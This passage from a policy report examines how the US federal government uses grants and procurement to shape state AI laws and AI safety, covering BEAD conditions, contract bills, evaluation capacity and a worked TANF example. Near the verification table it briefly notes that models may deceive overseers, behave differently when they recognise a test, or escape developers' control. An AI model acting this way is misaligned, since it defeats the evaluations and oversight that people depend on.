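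An NTIA spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast that the agency would turn to other uses once it knew roughly what the new round would cost. The publication's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) gives a timetable of up to 97 days to settle the list of locations, 90 days for bidding and 90 more for NTIA to approve the states' plans. If each step took its full time, NTIA would have the bids by about March 2027 and finish its approvals around June.

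The new round would also reduce the money available. Michael Santorelli, who heads a telecommunications policy institute at New York Law School, estimated that up to a million locations might qualify, at a cost of $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. That would leave about $12 billion to $15 billion. An NTIA slide deck gave a figure closer to 477,000 locations, which at the same cost per location would leave more than $16 billion. Under either estimate, enough money would remain for the AI condition to matter if NTIA imposed it.

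At the end of September, senators were again pressing NTIA, and states were still waiting to hear how they could use all of their money (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). Given NTIA's timetable, the AI condition had probably not cost any state BEAD money by the start of December 2026.

### Net neutrality as a test

NTIA did use BEAD to override state law in another field. California passed a strong net neutrality law in 2018, which forbids internet providers to block, slow down or charge extra for particular websites and apps. New York caps the price of broadband for low-income households. In October 2025 Roth announced that companies taking part in BEAD would be exempt from such laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2025) reported.

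The exemption became section 50 of the program's general terms, dated November 18, 2025. A state that accepts BEAD money promises not to enforce any rule on the rates, terms and conditions of broadband service, or any net neutrality or "utility-style" rule, against a company that receives a grant. Because the statute exempts NTIA from the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency could add the term without asking for public comment.

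The promise covers the company and its affiliates everywhere in the state. A provider that won a grant to connect 200 homes in the mountains of northern California would also be exempt in Los Angeles. The exemption lasts as long as the federal government keeps an interest in the project, which is 14 years in California, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026).

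NTIA also relies on the companies that benefit from the term, rather than its own inspectors, to check that states comply. Every state must copy a set paragraph word for word into its contract with each company, which gives the company a contractual right it can enforce against the state. NTIA's two-page leaflet *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026) tells companies not to sign a contract that lacks the paragraph and to report the state to a federal officer. The highway conditions, by contrast, depended on federal lawyers reading state statutes.

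New York accepted the federal terms but kept its price law, the Affordable Broadband Act (ABA). Its broadband office said all providers must follow all applicable laws, "including the ABA". NTIA seems to have begun circulating its leaflet within days of an April press release in which Governor Kathy Hochul praised both BEAD and the price law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*.

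California had until November 1, 2026 to accept $1.4 billion for its networks. Public Knowledge, an open-internet advocacy group that opposes section 50, estimated that the term could cost Californians between $5 billion and $16 billion by 2040, partly because they would lose cheap plans that regulators had required when telephone and cable companies merged. Even the low estimate is more than three times the grant.

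van Schewick (2026), in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, advised the state to challenge section 50 in court first and take the money afterwards, as the twenty states in the transportation case had done.

California accepted its BEAD award but disputed the conditions. In his acceptance letter of November 2, John Reynolds, the president of the state's utilities commission, wrote that the commission did not read the terms as requiring the state to stop enforcing its laws, according to Community Networks. The commission would sign contracts with the companies only after settling its disagreements with NTIA. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California was the last state to accept BEAD money. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) adds that the state meant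 to keep its "carrier of last resort" rules, which oblige a telephone company to serve anyone in its area who asks.

Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that, two days after the announcement, the administration was giving the letter little weight. A party that accepts an offer cannot normally change its terms by explaining how it prefers to read them. NTIA can also point to its leaflet, according to which a state's signature on the general terms is a commitment not to enforce. California's best protection is that none of the companies holds the right section 50 is meant to create until the state signs contracts with them. But if the commission waits long to sign, it will delay service to some 270,000 homes and businesses.

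Reynolds also complained that the terms were vague. That objection is weak for the ban on net neutrality rules, which section 50 defines in detail. It is stronger for "other utility-style rules", because it is unclear whether a telephone company's duty to serve everyone counts as one.

A lawsuit over section 50 would be easier for the government to defend than one over AI laws, because net neutrality and price rules apply directly to the companies that build BEAD networks and affect how much those companies can earn from them. If NTIA lost on section 50, the AI condition would have little chance. A win would help the AI condition mainly by showing how far a court is willing to review the agency's decisions.

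### Whether states slowed down

States passed many AI laws while Washington was threatening them. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025, many of them narrow. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas signed a broad AI law on June 22, nine days before the Senate struck the moratorium, even though Texas had the largest BEAD allocation of any state, about $3.3 billion. California enacted SB 53 that September. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, after Trump issued his order.

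These examples show that the threat did not stop determined states, but not how many bills it discouraged. Legislators drop bills for many reasons and seldom say which. Colorado postponed its AI law in August 2025, before the order, and its governor, Jared Polis, already disliked the law enough to support a federal ban on state AI rules. A simple count of delayed laws would wrongly attribute delays like Colorado's to the funding threat.

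The clearest case of a funding threat stopping a state bill involves broadband. LAist's *California affordable internet mandate was yanked due to federal funding threats* reports that in 2025 a California legislator, Tasha Boerner, withdrew a bill that would have required cheap internet plans for poor households, and blamed the Trump administration. Her explanation disappointed local campaigners, and a sponsor can use a federal threat as cover for dropping a bill that is already in trouble. Still, she withdrew the bill months before NTIA wrote section 50, so an unwritten condition may have been enough to stop it.

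Bullock expected the AI order to work the same way. The risk of losing money, or of waiting years for it during a lawsuit, could discourage a legislature even if the state would eventually win. He thought the pressure would fall mostly on conservative states, whose politicians are reluctant to fight a Republican president. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, two conservative policy analysts he quotes, had argued about the 2025 bill that small rural states need broadband money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it and keep their technology laws.

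California and New York both took the money that came with section 50. California did so even though it had about 100 lawsuits pending or decided against the administration and a far larger economy than any other state. If it would not turn down $1.4 billion to protect a law it had defended for eight years, few states would refuse a grant to protect an AI law. Like California and New York, most would more likely accept the grant, keep claiming the right to enforce the law, and leave the federal government to decide whether to take the money back.

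## Proposals to require AI safety through federal money, and how much leverage it gives

While the White House was trying to use grants against state AI laws, members of Congress and outside groups proposed using federal money to make AI safer. Nearly all their proposals concern what agencies buy, and Congress has passed none of them.

### Two bills on federal purchases

Senators Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act in November 2023. The Senate bill and a House version would have required federal agencies and their vendors to follow NIST's voluntary guide to finding and managing AI risks, according to Mayer Brown's *Bills in US Congress Would Require Federal Agencies and Vendors to Implement* (2024). Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

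Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a new version in May 2026 with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. The March draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), goes further than the guide. NIST would write minimum requirements for AI systems that agencies, or contractors acting for them, use or operate, and standards for testing AI that agencies buy. NIST would send each standard it judged ready to the Commerce Secretary, who could make it binding in the same way as NIST's cybersecurity standards for agencies.

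The draft sets no deadline for the minimum requirements and exempts national security systems. It also does not assign anyone to check contractors, although NIST's standards would have to be precise enough for an assessor to judge compliance. A company that runs a system for an agency would clearly have to comply, but the developer that supplied the underlying model might not. The bill went to the House Science Committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

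The U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) would have put safety duties into federal contracts. Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in June 2024. An agency could not have bought AI for a high-risk use, such as deciding who gets social services, unless the contract required continuing tests and reports of any "adverse incident", including wrongly denying someone a benefit. The agency could have suspended the system if its risks became unacceptable, and could have demanded documents from both the developer and the company operating it. Agencies would have done most of the checking themselves, and the GAO would have reviewed the documentation rules after a year.

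The Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill in July 2024 on a party-line vote, according to a note on JD Supra, a website for law-firm publications. Peters filed an amended version on December 16, according to FastDemocracy's *PREPARED for AI Act*. That left less than three weeks for a floor vote, which never took place. If the bill had passed, OMB could not have dropped incident reporting from its purchasing rules the following April.

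Other bills in the outgoing Congress also address purchasing. Lieu and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, combined more than 20 proposals, including some on procurement, in the American Leadership in AI Act. The law firm K&L Gates, in *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), did not expect it to affect companies soon. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two more bills. One would bar agencies from buying politically biased language models, and the other would bar contractors from using certain AI applications linked to countries such as China. All three bills were still at the first stage of the legislative process in August.

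### Making contracts depend on a model evaluation

Several groups want agencies to buy only from developers whose models have been through a safety evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, set out a detailed version in a letter to President Trump in May. Its proposal would cover developers that had spent $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year or earned $500 million a year from AI. To win federal contracts, they would have to complete an evaluation before release and receive a "greenlight". The tests would cover at least cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Commerce Department's AI standards center would supply the technical expertise.

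The group also asked that officials step aside from a review if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. This would be important if a company such as Anthropic needed a favourable review while suing the Pentagon. The letter also urged Trump to seek a statute, since a later president could easily reverse an order.

The idea also has support on the right. *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities*, published by the conservative news outlet The Daily Signal, calls on OMB to make continuing safety testing and reporting a condition of government contracts. OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI law includes a "procurement gate". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that this gate, like the blueprint's evaluations and audits, depends on groundwork that OpenAI did not spell out.

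For a few weeks in spring 2026, the White House seemed likely to adopt something similar. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked about releasing models only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug". GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* predicted that such an order would create a formal evaluation requirement for contractors. But the order Trump signed on June 2 made the review voluntary, so a developer can decline it and still sell to agencies.

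Some states have written rules for their own AI purchases. Since February 2024, Connecticut agencies have had to assess an AI system for unlawful discrimination before they start using it. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom told California officials to draft certifications in which AI vendors would attest to their safeguards against illegal content, bias and civil-rights violations. Both states rely on self-assessment, and neither rule requires tests for dangerous capabilities.

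### What federal business is worth to a developer

A threat to stop buying works only if the seller needs the sale. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. As with Grok, withholding payment at such prices is no threat. The False Claims Act also deters much less, because triple damages on a $1 loss are $3, and the developer would mainly face the separate penalty of less than $30,000 for each false claim.

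The Defense Department's agreements are larger. In June 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, and in July it signed others of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Spread over two years, the maximum is $100 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of OpenAI's roughly $13 billion in 2025 revenue. The share has since shrunk as the developers have grown. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its sales were running at more than $30 billion a year, which would make $100 million about 0.3 percent of its sales.

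The government publishes no total for its spending on AI. Brookings researchers counted $675 million committed under AI contracts by August 2023, with options that could have raised the total to about $4.6 billion, but their count predates most agencies' purchases of chatbots. As a rough estimate, the government would spend $900 million a year if it paid $25 a month for each of the three million people who can use the Defense Department's AI platform. Even if one company received all of that money, it would equal 3 percent of Anthropic's annualized sales in April.

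Federal spending could grow much faster than this if agencies give long tasks to AI agents and pay by the amount of text the agents process, as they do under GSA's October agreement with Anthropic. But private customers are also adopting agents, so the government's share may not rise.

Traditional defence suppliers depend much more on federal contracts than AI companies do. Lockheed Martin earned 73 percent of its $71 billion in 2024 sales from the US government, most of the rest from foreign governments, and only about 1 percent from commercial customers. It could not survive in its present form without the Pentagon's business, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic could lose every federal contract and keep nearly all its revenue. Even so, dependence doesn't guarantee compliance, since many defence suppliers signed the cybersecurity clauses and then broke them.

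Federal business is worth more to a developer than the revenue it brings in, because it also reassures banks, hospitals and other cautious buyers. The government's strongest pressure on Anthropic came from frightening its other customers, and the California court ruled against Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company. A safety rule that covered only federal purchases would be easier to defend in court but would put much less money at stake.

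### Which companies a clause would miss

A mandatory flow-down clause would cover both the cloud company or consultancy that sells a model to an agency and the developer that licenses the model to that seller. Nearly all the leading American developers sell to the government in one of these ways, so such a clause would cover most of today's important models.

A contract clause would miss the developer of an open-weight model that a contractor downloads, because the two have no subcontract to put it in. It would also miss a start-up that sells companion chatbots only to the public, and a laboratory that trains a very powerful model but sells nothing. A company could also build a separate version for the government and follow the clause only for that one.

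Unreleased models are the largest gap. Developers use their newest models internally for months, during which a model could be stolen or developers could lose control of it. A clause covering only purchased products would not reach those models, but one covering a developer's whole business would invite the objection that defeated the vaccine mandate.

### Which duties anyone can check

| Duty | How to check it today | Who could do so |
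|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan or test results | Read the document | A contracting officer |
| Test benefits software on past claims | Repeat the test on a fresh sample | State auditors or the funding agency |
| Protect model weights from theft | Inspect networks and access records | Cybersecurity assessors with extra training |
| Report serious incidents | Inspect the reporting procedure; hidden incidents stay hidden | Auditors, and insiders who come forward |
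| Test for help with cyberattacks or weapons | Run specialist evaluations before release | The Commerce Department's center and a few private groups |
| Ensure that a model will not deceive its overseers | No agreed test exists | Nobody yet |

The duties that matter most for catastrophic risk are at the bottom of the table. Testers can measure whether a model finds security flaws, but a poor score may only mean that they did not know how to get the best work out of the model. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that outside expertise is scarce because most of the people able to evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them.

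The time available for evaluation is also short. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's major releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 30-day review would have taken up less than a fifth of the gap in 2023 but would take up more than half of it now. If agencies could use only evaluated models, they would often be a version behind private customers.

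The federal government's main AI evaluator is a small center within NIST. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

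The center tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. These agreements give the center experience that no other civilian agency has, but it cannot stop a release or order a developer to submit a model.

The center's leadership has also been unstable. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a Taiwanese report that cites Reuters. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, said that in October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

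If federal contracts depended on the center's assessments, whoever controlled the center could decide which companies could sell to the government. Close White House control would make that power easier to abuse, especially against a developer that had criticised the administration. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will ask how the changes in leadership and staff have affected the center's capacity and independence.

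### A worked example: testing benefits software

Verification is much easier for state benefits, because auditors can compare the software's decisions with the correct ones. Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays for cash aid to poor families, is a suitable grant for a testing condition. Each state receives a nearly fixed sum every year, about $16.5 billion in total across the states.

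Suppose Congress amended the TANF statute as follows:

1. The condition applies to any AI system whose output is a principal basis for deciding whether a family receives aid. The PREPARED for AI Act used similar wording.
2. Before using the system, and every year afterwards, the state draws at random 1,000 past applicants whom its staff found eligible, or takes all of them if there are fewer.
3. The state runs the system on these cases and publishes the share that it would have turned away. If the share is above 5 percent, the state stops using the system until it passes.
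4. From fiscal 2029, the health department withholds 2 percent of the grant from a state that uses such a system without doing this.

If the software wrongly rejected 30 of the 1,000 eligible applicants, the state could be fairly confident that the true rate of wrongful rejections was between 2 and 4 percent. The test would not detect approvals of ineligible people, but states already have a financial reason to look for those.

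The health department could not impose this condition alone, because the TANF statute forbids federal officials to regulate states' conduct beyond what it expressly provides. Congress could impose it, and would be stating the duty and the penalty clearly and in advance, as *Pennhurst* requires. Because the condition concerns how a state runs the funded programme, it would satisfy even Justice O'Connor. A state could avoid the duty by refusing the money or having its staff decide every case.

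The remaining limit is coercion, which depends on the cost of refusing. The figures for a large and a small state are approximate:

| | California | Wyoming |
|---|---|---|
| TANF grant per year | $3.6 billion | $18 million |
| Loss at 2 percent | $72 million | $360,000 |
| State budget for one year | $320 billion | $5 billion |
| Loss as a share of the budget | 0.02 percent | 0.007 percent |

Both losses are far below the half of one percent that the Supreme Court called mild encouragement in *Dole*. Congress already uses a penalty of this size in the same programme, where a state can lose up to 2 percent for not joining a system that checks applicants' incomes against other records. A state that loses TANF money must replace it from its own funds the next year, so families should not lose out because their state refused. Few federal grants have such a rule, which is a good reason to choose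 TANF.

It is harder to say whether a penalty this small would persuade states to comply. Having staff review 1,000 files at an hour each would cost perhaps $60,000. Wyoming has only a few hundred families on cash aid, so its test would cost less, and complying would be cheaper than losing $360,000. But if Congress also required an independent technical audit costing half a million dollars, Wyoming would save money by refusing. Congress could raise the penalty to 10 percent without coming close to the share of state budgets at stake in the Medicaid case.

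Congress could also use the way Medicaid pays for software. The federal government normally covers half of a state's administrative costs, but it pays 75 percent of the cost of running an approved eligibility system and 90 percent of the cost of building one. Suppose a state spends $10 million a year running its system. If Congress reserved the higher rate for tested software, the state would receive $5 million instead of $7.5 million if it refused to test. The loss would rise with the state's software spending, so it would suit small and large states better than withholding a percentage of the whole grant.

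Enforcement would still depend on the health department unless Congress also gave families a clear right to sue. Publishing the results would at least let journalists and legal-aid lawyers see which states had done no testing.

### Regulating developers directly

Congress could instead regulate AI companies under its power over interstate commerce, whether or not they sell to the government. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Steptoe's summary lists these main duties:

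| Who is bound | Duty |
|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; pass an independent compliance audit every year |
| Very large frontier developers | Retain a government-licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a single violation lasting 100 days would cost as much as losing a year of the largest Defense Department agreement. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one the developer used only internally, which no contract clause could do.

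Direct regulation would therefore close most of the gaps that flow-down leaves. Verification would still be a problem, because the licensed assessors would need the same scarce experts and unfinished tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in August that developers also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, because progress in that area could make any fixed standard outdated.

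The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own disclosure requirements on catastrophic AI risk. California, New York and Illinois have already passed such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The report supports mandatory transparency because AI technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If the federal audits proved weak, those states could not make up for them with disclosure requirements of their own.

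Purchasing rules can take effect faster than legislation. GSA put its AI clause into force about seven months after the first draft, while Congress has been considering direct regulation for years. A purchasing rule could also create demand for assessors and testers before a broader law requires their work. But it is a poor substitute for that law, because the developers with the most dangerous models can also most easily afford to lose federal sales.

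### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, with 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by WilmerHale's count. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models, companies' liability for harm and data centres' electricity costs, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. The Reuters report mentions no plan for a funding condition. Trahan will push for the testing and liability bills, and she argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan 2026) that her party cannot wait for the 2028 election.

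Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, so he would probably veto such bills. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every Democrat voted to override, supporters would still need up to 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Overcoming a Senate filibuster would take about five Republicans.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to put AI rules into bills that Congress must pass every year. AI requirements for contractors would fit easily into the annual defence authorisation act, which already sets rules for contractors and led to the CMMC programme. The president can veto that act too, but Congress overrode Trump's veto of the 2021 version, which contains the NIST provisions on AI that Lieu's purchasing bill would amend.
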